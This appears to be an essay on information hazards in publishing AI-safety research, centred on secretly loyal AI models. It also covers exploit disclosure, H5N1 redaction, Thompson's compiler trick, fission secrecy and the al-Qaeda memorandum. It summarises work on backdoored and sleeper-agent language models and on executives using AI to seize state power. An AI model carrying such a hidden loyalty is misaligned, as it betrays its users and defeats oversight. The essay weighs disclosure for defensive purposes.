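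There were also real victims. Greig reports that the security firm Dream found 24 compromised firewalls and attributed the attacks, most of them on 23 and 24 October, to a Chinese group. The attackers started with a list of about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed it to 240 targets. On 22 of the 24, they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) describes another intrusion, in which attackers obtained password data from a European government body.

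Nobody observed the wave of mass hacking that many, including Whittaker, had feared. He thinks the coordinated release of fixes helped prevent it, as did the difficulty of exploiting the flaws. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the emergency had been real or an overreaction. The published accounts do not trace any particular breach to the early leak. Its effect may have been small, or hard to detect among everything else that happened that week.

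Defenders have done worse with other flaws. On 17 July 2026 WordPress, a system for building websites, released a security update. *wp2shell in the Wild*, by ELLIO, a company that runs its own decoys, describes how attackers worked out the flaw from the fix and were searching for unpatched sites by the following morning. Mass exploitation began in under 48 hours. In April, hosting companies had only about 27 hours between a private warning about a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, and the publication of a working exploit, according to the independent researcher behind rfxn. The researcher also found a possible sign that one attacker had known of the flaw about four months earlier.

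The premise that defenders will be too slow is true only in some cases, and how hard the flaw is to exploit seems to matter a great deal. In the PHP case, most attackers could not get in even with a public description and public exploits. The WordPress case shows another problem. The fix itself supplied the detail, because a patch has to change the faulty code and anyone can compare the old version with the new one.

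Institutions usually fix their weaknesses far more slowly than software companies do. A legislature may need years to pass a law that limits who can command military AI, and must debate the weakness in public while it does. On the other hand, a method that fails on most targets would be much less useful to someone with one chance to attack one government than to a hacker who can scan 19,000 firewalls for weak ones. There are only a few governments and leading AI companies to attack, and each is different.

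### When AI can supply the missing detail

The PHP flaws also show how AI can make a hint more useful to attackers. People knew about the bugs in 2024 but could not exploit them until two years later, when researchers could do so with AI. The old reports had seemed harmless because they lacked a working method, and they became dangerous even though their text had not changed. Calif's researchers were experts, so this does not show that AI would have done the same for a beginner. But a judgement based on what readers can do with a text today may become outdated.

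The attack on the firewalls suggests, more tentatively, that published detail adds less than it used to. Dream's researchers found that the attackers had used a custom exploit, not a copy of any public one, and thought the attackers had developed it independently. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026), which counts 25 servers where Greig counts 24, reports that the attackers had installed Anthropic's Claude Code, a tool that writes software, and had set up another tool to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The style and consistency of almost 40 scripts also pointed to AI assistance. If attackers can produce a working exploit themselves, withholding somebody else's does little to stop them.

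This evidence is only suggestive. Dream inferred the use of AI from installed tools and coding style, which do not show how much of the work the AI did. The attackers also used the same underlying concept as the public exploits, so they may well have learned something from them.

Because of these two effects, as AI improves, cutting the specifics from a paper removes less risk (R − R₁ in the notation of the subtraction tests) and leaves more behind (R₁). An author who removes the methods but keeps a sentence about where the weakness lies may have removed the part that readers could most easily replace.

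The value of a hint may not keep growing, however. Using a weakness involves finding it and then working out how to exploit it. A hint is most useful when AI can work out how to exploit a weakness but can't find one. Once AI can also search for weaknesses, a hint saves only some computing time. The attackers who were active on 17 October may already have been in that position, if they found the flaws themselves rather than stealing the details.

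AI is most useful for filling gaps in technical methods, because a computer can test them. It can't deduce from public sources which safeguard a particular company has quietly dropped, so unpublished facts about institutions remain valuable. A leak of such facts may also become more harmful when a model can read thousands of pages of them at once. A model can write a plan in seconds, but neither the model nor the reader can try it out. Developers also train many models to refuse requests for this kind of help, though how well that works depends on the model and on who controls it.

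This makes unpublished facts about named institutions the most serious data hazard in analyses of power grabs. Technical methods come next, at least while they are hard to rediscover. A general plan assembled from public material adds little risk, since anyone can produce something similar and nobody knows whether it would work.

### Redaction and its limits

The usual remedy for dangerous detail is to publish the findings without it. The best-known attempt involved H5N1, a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but does not spread easily between humans. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin separately produced altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US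 government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments.

The board reversed its position in March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, and both appeared in full within a few months. Redaction was difficult partly because scientists who monitored bird flu had a legitimate use for the list of mutations, and the government had no workable way to give it only to them. Atanda and colleagues cite critics who complain that the government has rarely consulted the board about difficult experiments, and that the board has not helped with any since that dispute.

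Even successful redaction would not have hidden the fact that scientists could make H5N1 spread between mammals, because newspapers had reported it by the time the board made its recommendation. As with Google's withheld quantum circuits, the people most capable of using the method could now look for their own. Redaction would have mattered most for people with moderate skill, who could have saved a lot of work by knowing the mutations.

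Atanda and colleagues at the research organisation RAND propose a more systematic procedure for biosecurity research. Before a project is approved, its leader fills in a form that asks whether the work is likely to produce hazardous information. A longer form follows within eight weeks of the start, and by the project's midpoint at the latest. The team repeats both forms at the end in case something unexpected has turned up. Reviewers score the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a matrix of the two scores places the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work proceeds freely, while high-risk work may continue with limits on publishing sensitive details such as methods or data. In rare cases, the organisation may halt a project.

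Most of these measures address data hazard. The definition Atanda and colleagues use to select concerning information does too, since it covers information that someone could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification". A protocol fits that definition, but a bare idea does not, because it would need much more work before anyone could misuse it. (A modification that is large for a person working alone may be minor for someone with a good AI model.) Of the measures, only halting a project early also addresses idea hazard, because nobody can learn the idea from work that was never done, although a researcher who has already announced the plan has revealed the idea.

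The scheme relies heavily on self-regulation, with an independent review body as a check. If an AI company used the scheme to decide what its employees could publish about missing safeguards, the reviewers would have to be independent of the company's executives, not just of the research team.

A simpler proposal appears in the comments on an online version of *A research agenda for secret loyalties*. A reader wrote that the technology seemed very "dual use", meaning useful for harm as well as good. One author, speaking only personally, agreed. The author thought it good, and arguably necessary, to build prototypes of secretly loyal models so that researchers could develop defences before real attacks arrived, but bad to explain how to make such models. One option was to build them and report what researchers learned by studying them, but not how they were made.

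That would withhold the most reusable technical detail, but it would also hinder the research somewhat. The agenda calls for reproducible models, and other laboratories cannot reproduce a model from a paper that omits the method. It also recommends releasing the models as shared infrastructure, with standards for responsible disclosure. Other teams could then test their detection tools on the same model without knowing how to build it. But they would have to trust its makers that it resembled what a real attacker would produce. A released model is also itself detailed data, from which a skilled reader might work out part of the method.

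Even if researchers withheld the method, readers of such a study would still learn that they had made a model secretly loyal to someone, and how well the available audits had detected it.

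## Idea hazard: the case of secret AI loyalties

An author who withholds the method of making a secretly loyal model still has to state the idea, which fits in one sentence: whoever controls the development of an AI system could make it serve them while it appears to serve its users. Anyone who thinks it dangerous to publish that sentence has to defend four premises:

1. Some people who could act on the idea did not already have it.
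2. Publication gives it to them.
3. Having it makes them more likely to attempt something.
4. The benefit to defenders does not cancel the harm.

The argument fails if any one of these is false, and there is a good objection to each.

### The idea before April 2025

Most of the idea is decades old. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the programmer Ken Thompson described a trick he had played with a compiler, the program that translates code written by people into a form a computer can run. His altered compiler put a hidden entrance into another program. It also passed the alteration on to new versions of itself, so he could delete every trace from the source code without removing the entrance. He concluded that you can't trust code you did not write yourself, "especially code from companies that employ people like me."

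Davidson and colleagues' claim that a loyalty could spread from one generation of AI systems to the next has almost the same structure as the argument in Thompson's lecture. A reader who knew the lecture could have reached the claim with little further reasoning, so it posed less of an idea hazard in 2025 than its place in the Forethought report might suggest.

Thompson had read about the possibility of this trick in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, explain that the document was their own 1974 evaluation of Multics, an operating system that the Air Force wanted to use for secret work. They had also tested a simpler kind of tampering by planting a harmless trap door (a hidden way past the system's protections) in the development system at MIT, and confirmed that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then delivered it to a computer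 in the Pentagon. Their report also warned about malicious developers, although during the Cold War they mainly expected foreign spies. So by 1974, people could already read about a tool that passes on its own corruption, an insider who might plant something like it, and a military customer who might receive it.

The idea reached machine learning later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model performs well in the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few insignificant digits in any application and get the loan approved.

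"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two results about detection. If examiners can only query a model, a backdoor can be hidden in any model, and without the key it is not feasible to find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. If examiners can also see the model's complete description and its training data, a backdoor can still be undetectable, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of model. Both results assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. In the paper, a dishonest contractor plants the backdoor, and the example crime is loan fraud.

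In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which Davidson and colleagues cite. They trained language models to behave well until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. That behaviour did not serve any particular person.

The April 2025 report gave the hidden behaviour a political purpose. The AI's principal wants to rule a country, whereas Thompson's intruder wanted to log in to a computer. The report also made the culprit an executive, who can openly order an AI workforce to do the tampering, rather than a rogue programmer, who has to hide it from colleagues. It traced a route from a company's internal systems to the government and the army. The underlying change is that a secretly loyal AI system could carry out the power grab itself, while a backdoor only lets in a person who must then do the rest.

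Even these additions had precedents in fiction. In the film *RoboCop* (1987), a company sells a city a robotic police officer with a hidden directive not to act against the company's senior executives. In *Revenge of the Sith* (2005), which millions of people have seen, an army secretly loyal to the head of government turns on its commanders at his secret order, and he then makes himself emperor.

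But a plot twist gives nobody a reason to think secret AI loyalties are feasible. The report combined existing ideas into a claim about real companies and argued that it was plausible. The premise that capable people lacked the idea is therefore weak for anyone with a background in computer security, and stronger for a politician or general who had seen it only in films.

### How the idea travels

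Thompson's case is good evidence that a bare idea can be enough for a prepared reader to build a working version. According to Multicians, a website about the history of Multics, the Air Force report mentioned the compiler trick only "in a few lines". Thompson built something that worked from those lines, and he remembered the idea after he had forgotten where he read it. But he was one of the best programmers of his generation, and he used the result to warn people.

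The objection is that anyone able to use the idea will get it anyway. In Davidson and colleagues' own scenario, Nathan Reeves gets it from his AI adviser rather than a report. The adviser suggests secret loyalties when he tells it he is afraid of what the Pentagon will do with his technology. The scenario is fictional, but AI systems that become good enough at strategy to help with a coup should also be able to suggest one of its better-known methods, unless their developers have trained them to refuse.

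Timing strengthens the objection. Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, because the work would require too many people. They expected this to change once AI could do the research. A reader who first learned of the idea in April 2025 therefore could not use it until later, and in the meantime would have had many other chances to hear of it or think of it. Publication matters only if the reader would not otherwise have had the idea by the time it became usable.

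### Fission and the failure of secrecy

The fission bomb is Bostrom's example of an idea hazard. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anybody knew of an element that could sustain one. Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In January 1939 he learned that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough new neutrons, they could split more nuclei, and a bomb might be possible.

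Szilard asked other physicists not to publish on the question. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", though in March he agreed to delay his group's results at Columbia University. By then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already reported that fission releases neutrons. Szilard's friends cabled Paris to propose that papers circulate privately among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Joliot refused. He believed in open science and feared losing credit and funding to less scrupulous rivals. He had also seen a news report that wrongly suggested the Americans had already announced the important result.

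On 22 April his group published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Weart thinks the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

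This is the best historical evidence that publishing an idea can lead governments to act on it. The evidence is imperfect, because the German physicists already knew about fission and could see where it might lead. The number they got from Paris made that possibility look practical.

Secrecy worked better for details than for the idea of a chain reaction, which was already widely known by 1940. That year Fermi and a student measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few. This makes it a good moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but the head of his department persuaded him not to. German physicists later made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the carbon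 figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

From the summer of 1940, a committee organised by the physicist Gregory Breit screened American papers on fission before publication. This left a gap in the journals, which the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed. According to a review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flerov inferred that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one. He already had the idea of a bomb and had failed to interest his colleagues or officials in it. He learned from the gap that the Americans were taking the idea seriously. The reviewer doubts that his letter alone would have changed Soviet policy.

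### Having an idea and acting on it

The Soviet government had much better information than Flerov did. In October 1941 a spy delivered a report in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. According to the historian David Holloway, the government did nothing at first because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence service, suspected that the report was a trick (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

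Stalin ordered a small atomic bomb project in September 1942. Holloway estimates that it still involved no more than about a thousand people in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for 400 more. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his first priority, even though the country had lost some 26 million people in the war. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people.

The Soviet leaders had therefore known of the idea, and had expert calculations to support it, for almost four years before they fully committed. The explosion showed everybody that a bomb would work. When captured German physicists heard the news on the BBC, Werner Heisenberg at first thought some dilettante had fooled the Americans. Three hours later he and his colleagues accepted the news and began to discuss how much material such a bomb would need.

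We can't tell from Hiroshima how much the demonstration that a bomb could work contributed on its own to the Soviet bomb program. The bombing also gave Stalin a new reason to want a bomb, because his chief rival had one and had used it. Soviet scientists also had information from Klaus Fuchs, which included a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions, according to a 1995 publication of the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

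Fuchs also gave the Soviet Union an idea that had no effect for years. According to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), this was radiation implosion, which later became central to the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists did not see its importance. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam, who eventually used it in the American design, did not see it either until about March 1951. Soviet designers arrived at the equivalent design only in 1954.

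Having an idea therefore makes an attempt more likely only if somebody with authority also believes that the idea is practical and worth pursuing. A published argument can help persuade them, particularly if it comes with evidence. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have now built proof-of-concept models with secret loyalties. These models are closer to the laboratory results of 1939 than to Hiroshima, since they show that part of the idea works but not that anyone could use it to take over a state.

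### Where the comparison fails

The nuclear comparison is flawed in several ways, some of which favour publishing and some of which don't. The most worrying difference for publication is manpower. Building a bomb required a government and an enormous industry, so for years the Soviet physicists could do little with their idea. An executive whose AI systems did the research might need hardly any human help, and so could try the idea much sooner after having it.

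On the other hand, there may never be a public demonstration of a secret loyalty like that of nuclear weapons in 1945, because a secret loyalty that works stays hidden at least until its principal uses it. If investigators caught one first, other people would learn that secret loyalties can be built, but also that whoever builds one can be found out.

Szilard's plan would also backfire here. He wanted trusted laboratories to share their results with each other and keep them from dictators. But the people most likely to build secret loyalties into AI work at the leading laboratories, so confining the idea to those laboratories would keep it from outsiders who might check on them.

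For the fourth premise, the most important difference from fission is that knowing about secret loyalties lets governments take precautions. They can test the systems they buy and avoid relying on a single supplier. Knowing about fission didn't protect a city from a bomb, and a government that feared one could do little except try to build its own.

### What defenders cannot check for

One argument for publication rests on a difference in who already has the idea. The people most likely to instil a secret loyalty are insiders at AI companies, who know that training can change a model's goals or whom it obeys. They could easily wonder whether a model could be trained to obey them. Auditors, legislators and procurement officers, however, can't check for something they have never thought of. Publication helps defenders more if most of the likely culprits already have the idea and most of the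 people who should stop them don't.

In Goldwasser and colleagues' example, a bank unaware that a model could have secret loyalties tests a loan model on applications that the training company has not seen, finds the model accurate, and accepts it. This is a sensible way to test whether the model works, but it can't show whether the model also secretly serves someone else's interests.

Many of the safeguards in the Forethought report would seem pointless to someone unaware of the idea of secret loyalties. A procurement officer concerned only with price and performance would probably cut the following three. Davidson and colleagues recommend that an army buy autonomous systems from several suppliers, but add that this is not enough if all the suppliers rely on AI from one project, because that project could corrupt everything they make. They also propose off-switches that do not depend on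 the AI system's own judgement, and logs of any AI research that someone could use to instil a loyalty.

A little algebra shows how much the argument has to establish. Suppose that publication increases the number of attempts by a fraction *a*, and that better defences reduce each attempt's chance of success by a fraction *d*. Publication then lowers the expected number of successful attempts if

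(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*) < 1, or equivalently *a* < *d* / (1 − *d*).

If defenders could cut the chance of success by a fifth, for example, publication would reduce the risk as long as attempts rose by less than a quarter. Nobody knows the value of either number. According to the asymmetry argument, *a* is small because the likely culprits don't need to be told about the idea. The argument also depends on *d* being greater than zero, which requires somebody to read the warning and act on it. If nobody does, any increase in attempts adds to the risk.

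The history of the compiler trick gives mixed evidence about that. Karger and Schell say that their few lines led to a formal defence as well as to Thompson's program. The strictest class of the US government's later security standard required suppliers to build new versions of a system with a tightly controlled compiler. But nobody found the trap door they had planted in Multics until about a year after their report appeared, even though the report hinted at it. It was discovered when it caused an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. In 2002 they complained that most products on the market still lacked protections that Multics had in the 1970s. Defenders who have heard of a problem may still take decades to deal with it, or never do so.

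Specialist auditors learned less from the 2025 report than the argument suggests, because backdoors were already a familiar subject in machine learning. Goldwasser and colleagues cite several earlier experiments and had urged researchers to look for ways to neutralise undetectable backdoors. Some have since done so. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) cites a 2025 paper, co-written by Goldwasser, on removing backdoors without detecting them. Before the report, though, auditors may have had no reason to suspect their own clients' chief executives. Legislators and procurement officers had more to learn, since few of them read papers on cryptography.

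### Powerful people without technical imagination

The usual reply to the asymmetry argument is that it considers only one kind of culprit. Some people have the power to demand a secret loyalty but would not have thought of it. A head of state may know nothing about how companies train models, and a general may assume an AI system either follows orders or malfunctions. An explanation in plain English could give them the idea.

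This argument has some merit. Beria did not believe an accurate report on the atomic bomb, and a government whose leaders had more technical imagination might have started its own bomb program sooner. Similarly, the idea of a secret loyalty might lead an opportunistic actor to see an ordinary procurement contract as an easy chance to seize power.

But even an unimaginative ruler knows about spies, since rulers have placed agents in other people's armies and ministries for thousands of years. Davidson and colleagues introduce secret loyalty by comparing it with a human spy. Such a ruler would learn from the comparison only that a machine could do the spy's job, pass its tests and exist in a great many copies. The ruler might not even want a secretly loyal AI, because a head of state can openly press for systems that obey the head of state, which is simpler and doesn't require hiding anything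 from the engineers.

A ruler who wanted a secret loyalty would also have to ask somebody to create it. Today, that would mean asking engineers, most of whom could think of the method themselves and any of whom could refuse or tell others. This protection would disappear if AI systems took over the engineers' work and obeyed whoever was in charge. The reply is therefore right that publication carries some risk from a real group of readers, but the group is small, and the risk depends on a degree of automation that would give its members many other ways to get the same advice.

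### What an author can still withhold

Redaction does not solve an idea hazard, because removing the idea from a paper about secret loyalties would leave it without a subject. A vaguer paper could discuss protecting models from "tampering" and recommend secure training data and independent tests, without saying who would tamper or why. Defenders would get some useful precautions from it, but probably not the most important ones, since most security rules are written to protect a company's leaders from everyone else. Davidson and colleagues want security that also restrains senior executives, which is hard to ask for without giving the reason.

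Delay helps only until somebody else publishes. When Joliot's first paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the number of neutrons per fission was still unpublished and could be withheld. With a bare idea, nothing remains to withhold once it is public. Even before then, delay gains only the time it takes other people to have the same idea. In 1939 very few laboratories could do the experiment that worried Szilard, and two of them got the result within weeks of each other. Delay would probably gain less time for the idea of a secret loyalty, because people can think of it without a laboratory.

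Private briefing has the same time limit, and choosing whom to brief is also difficult. Heads of government and AI company executives have the most authority to prevent secret loyalties, but they are also the people most able to use them. Briefing only this group would leave out the opposition politicians, journalists and junior employees who might object. Briefing only auditors and procurement officers would be safer, but auditors often need legal powers to examine a company's models, and a legislature can hardly grant those powers without publicly debating their purpose.

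None of these options has been available for the main idea since April 2025. Trying to withdraw it now would probably attract more readers. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

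## Attention hazard: making a known possibility salient

The idea of secret AI loyalties is already public, so the only hazard most new writing about it can add is an attention hazard. Bostrom takes such hazards seriously because searching for a good method takes a lot of time and effort.

### How a warning shortens a search

Defenders have limited budgets, so they have to work out which threats are worst. This is part of the search an adversary would otherwise have to do. If defenders discuss their conclusions in public, the adversary can start with the threats that worry defenders most.

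A simple model gives a rough idea of how much time an adversary could save when defenders draw attention to particular methods. Suppose there are *N* methods, *k* of them would work, and the adversary investigates them one at a time in random order. Finding one that works takes (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) investigations on average, or about 20 if 4 out of 100 methods work. Suppose defenders then publish a list of the 5 methods that worry them most, and 2 of those work. An adversary who starts with the list needs 2 investigations on average. If each takes a month, the list saves about a year and a half, and somebody who would have given up after six months may now succeed.

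The saving is large only because the adversary started with so many options. Someone who starts with only five, two of which work, gains nothing from a list of the same five. The head of an AI company or a government is probably closer to this position than a terrorist is, because almost every way of taking over a state involves the same army and few institutions.

AI could also make it very easy to search for ways to seize power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Tom Davidson imagined the leader of an AI project secretly diverting 1% of the project's computing power to this search, which he thought might be equivalent to having a million capable people work on it. A leader with that much help would hardly need a published shortlist, but would first have to think of asking the AI for one.

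The word "attention" can cover three effects. A publication may remind someone of a route to seizing power that they had heard of but were not thinking about, raise their estimate of its chance of success, or signal that experts fear it.

These effects don't always occur together. A reminder does nothing for a person who is already considering the route. An article about how often coups fail might remind a reader of coups but also discourage them by lowering their estimate of the chance of success. The value of knowing what experts fear depends on what the adversary wants. Terrorists want to frighten people, so a weapon that already frightens people is attractive for that reason alone. A usurper gains little from frightening experts, who may respond by taking precautions. The experts' fear is useful to a usurper mainly as evidence that the route would work. That evidence is stronger if the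 experts have secret information, so a defence minister's warning is more hazardous than the same warning in an essay.

### The al-Qaeda memorandum

The best-known evidence that a warning can attract an adversary is a message dated 15 April 1999 from al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atef, the head of the group's military committee. Al-Zawahiri wrote that, despite the extreme danger of chemical and biological weapons, the group became aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

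That sentence describes all three effects. The enemy's statements brought the weapons to mind, showed that the enemy feared them, and made them sound easy to produce.

The message came from a computer that a looter took in Kabul after an American air raid in November 2001. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the Wall Street Journal bought the machine for $1,100, and US officials confirmed the files were authentic. Alan Cullison, the reporter who bought it, quoted the message in The Atlantic in 2004. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to invent the enemy's influence. But he was also arguing for the programme and may have simplified its history.

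Al-Zawahiri did not name the enemy who had spoken. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna suggest in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* that it may have been William Cohen, then the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population. This was a great exaggeration, since even 50 kilograms, more than twenty times as much, might kill anywhere from nobody to about 95,000 people, depending on the preparation, the weather and the size of the city. If al-Zawahiri was remembering Cohen's broadcast, the best example of an attention hazard involves a false claim, and so falls outside Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which covers only true information.

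Others explain al-Qaeda's interest differently. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced it to Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition and writes that al-Qaeda's leaders regarded acquiring such weapons as an obligation years before the September 2001 attacks. The chronology gives this view some support. Another article from the Combating Terrorism Center reports that the group stepped up its chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, before Cohen's broadcast. In 1998, a year before the message, Osama bin Laden declared acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty.

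These accounts could also be true if the warnings played a smaller role. Al-Qaeda may already have wanted some weapon of mass destruction, and American officials may have helped it decide which kind to look into. That would be enough for Bostrom's argument about search, because his adversary already intends to do harm.

The programme achieved little. Al-Zawahiri and Atef started it in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first specialist, a Pakistani microbiologist named Abdur Rauf Ahmed, reported that he could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax or a vaccine, and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree. He worked in Kandahar for several months of 2001 before the American-led invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory there.

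Experts disagree about how far Sufaat got. According to the Deccan Herald, the former CIA officer Rolf Mowatt-Larssen believes that al-Qaeda had acquired a laboratory and deadly strains by September 2001 but had not managed to turn the anthrax into a weapon. A US government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had thought. Others who have read the declassified letters doubt that the group ever had a dangerous strain. On any of these accounts, the warnings contributed at most to an attempt that produced no usable weapon. They may even have helped slightly by drawing the group's effort to a method much harder than it sounded, although the group can't have diverted much from its other plans on a budget of a few thousand dollars.

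One case cannot show how often warnings have this effect. Historians know about the message only because someone looted the computer that held it, and a group that heard the same warnings and ignored them would have had no reason to record that. Cohen spoke to a large audience on national television. To estimate the hazard, a researcher would need to know how many of those viewers were looking for a weapon and how many changed their plans. The message does show that the mechanism is real, or at least that one senior terrorist believed it had worked on him.

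### Who heard about secret loyalties after April 2025

The 80,000 Hours interview brought secret loyalties to a wider audience than the Forethought report alone would have reached. The host, Rob Wiblin, called them "a very live problem". Davidson thought the AI systems of the time were not clever enough for sophisticated deception, and did not consider undiscovered secret loyalties a risk yet. But he also argued that secret loyalties were more technically plausible than an AI developing a hidden agenda by accident, because somebody would be working hard to instil and conceal them. A listener could have lowered their estimate of the danger in 2025 and raised it for later years.

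The interview influenced at least one person's choice of project. Alfie Lamerton, who had founded Formation Research, an organisation concerned with AI and entrenched power, was looking for a project that was important, tractable and neglected. After hearing the interview, he wrote a proposal to build a secretly loyal model and test ways of detecting it. When he approached Forethought, its researchers were already looking for someone to do technical work on the subject. A few months later, he and his collaborators had built the first secretly loyal models.

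This is an example of the search mechanism affecting a defender. Lamerton had many options, investigating them took a lot of effort, and other people's concern helped him choose. But he had been in contact with Forethought before the interview, so he might well have chosen the same project without it.

*Secretly Loyal AIs*, an October 2025 post, drew heavily on the Forethought report. In January 2026, Forethought published *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, a rough note about stopping attackers who tamper with training data. The research agenda and the conference paper by Kwon and colleagues appeared later that year, as did *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, which examines when such systems could become capable of catastrophic harm.

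People then began to teach the subject. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertised a stream on secret loyalties with Lamerton and Joe Kwon as mentors, who were looking for applicants with machine-learning research experience, preferably with publications. Apart Research's *Secret Loyalties Hackathon* (2026), a weekend event in July organised with Formation Research, was open to people who had never worked on the topic, and one of its tracks was for governance researchers, forecasters and good writers. The page for its Montréal branch listed nine people as going. One participant wrote about the hackathon afterwards in *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, saying that AI safety had recently begun to appeal to them and that they wanted to use their skills.

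Attention had therefore spread from a research organisation to podcast listeners, machine-learning engineers and newcomers to AI safety. Fewer people were probably involved than the number of publications suggests, because the same names keep appearing. Davidson, for example, gave feedback on both the October post and the later one about how much to worry. Kwon and Lamerton commented on the later post, wrote the agenda and mentored the MATS stream.

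None of this is evidence about plotters, since an executive whom the podcast interested would not sign up for a hackathon. The apparent absence of attempts isn't reassuring either, because on Davidson's account anyone who wanted to instil a sophisticated loyalty in 2025 would have had to wait for better AI. Some people who attend such events will go on to work for AI companies, where they could in principle help an executive instil a loyalty but would also be well placed to notice an attempt.

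### When attention favours defenders

The obvious objection to worrying about salience is that defenders need it too. A legislator has hundreds of other problems to consider, and a warning helps them pick out this one in much the same way that it helps an adversary pick out an opportunity.

As with a new idea, publicity reduces the risk if *a* < *d*/(1 − *d*), where *a* is the fractional rise in attempts and *d* the fractional fall in each attempt's chance of success. For a known route, *a* depends on how many plotters were already paying attention. Suppose that a fraction *u* of the people who might attempt the route were not thinking about it, that publicity reaches all of them, and that they then attempt it as often as the others do. Then *a* = *u*/(1 − *u*), and the condition simplifies to

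*d* > *u*.

If nine in ten plausible plotters already had the route in mind, the publicity would be worthwhile as long as defenders used it to cut the chance of success by more than a tenth. If only half of them did, defenders would have to cut it by more than half. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that the publicity reaches every plotter. It is also optimistic, because it counts only the effect of bringing the route to mind. Publicity that also made success seem more likely would increase attempts among people who had already thought of the route.

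Public discussion has the greatest advantage over private warnings when there are many defenders and most of them are unaware of the threat. Calif could tell PHP's few maintainers about the flaws privately, but nobody can privately warn all the legislators, auditors, procurement officers and employees who might have to resist a power grab. Many of them would not recognise themselves as defenders until they had read about the threat.

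Defenders act slowly, which is a reason to warn them early. If Davidson was right that sophisticated secret loyalties were not yet feasible in 2025, institutions had some time to prepare while plotters could do little. Attention also fades, so a legislator who is worried this year can pass a law that remains in force, while an opportunist who reads about a route they can't yet use may forget it. This advantage shrinks if new articles keep reminding the opportunist.

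The argument fails where defenders can do nothing useful with a warning. In the same message, al-Zawahiri counted the great difficulty of defending against biological weapons as a point in their favour. Defenders may also fail to act on a warning they could use. In 2003 congressional investigators reported that the US Department of Defense had been selling surplus laboratory equipment suitable for making biological weapons, including 199 incubators and 521 centrifuges, for about a tenth of its original cost. Some buyers had resold it abroad. The sales that the investigators examined began in October 1999, while Cohen, who had given such warnings himself, was still in charge of the department.

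### Suppression as a source of attention

If publicity can do harm, trying to prevent it might seem the natural response, but Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires.

His example, Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, fits the definition of an attention hazard unusually well because much of its content was already public. Robarge (2025), the CIA's chief historian, explains in a review of Tim Tate's history *To Catch a Spy* that two earlier books contained much of what Wright had to say about MI5, the British security service. Margaret Thatcher's government spent £3 million trying to stop publication and discussion of the memoir, but British readers could easily get the American edition. The book appeared in 11 languages and made Wright a millionaire.

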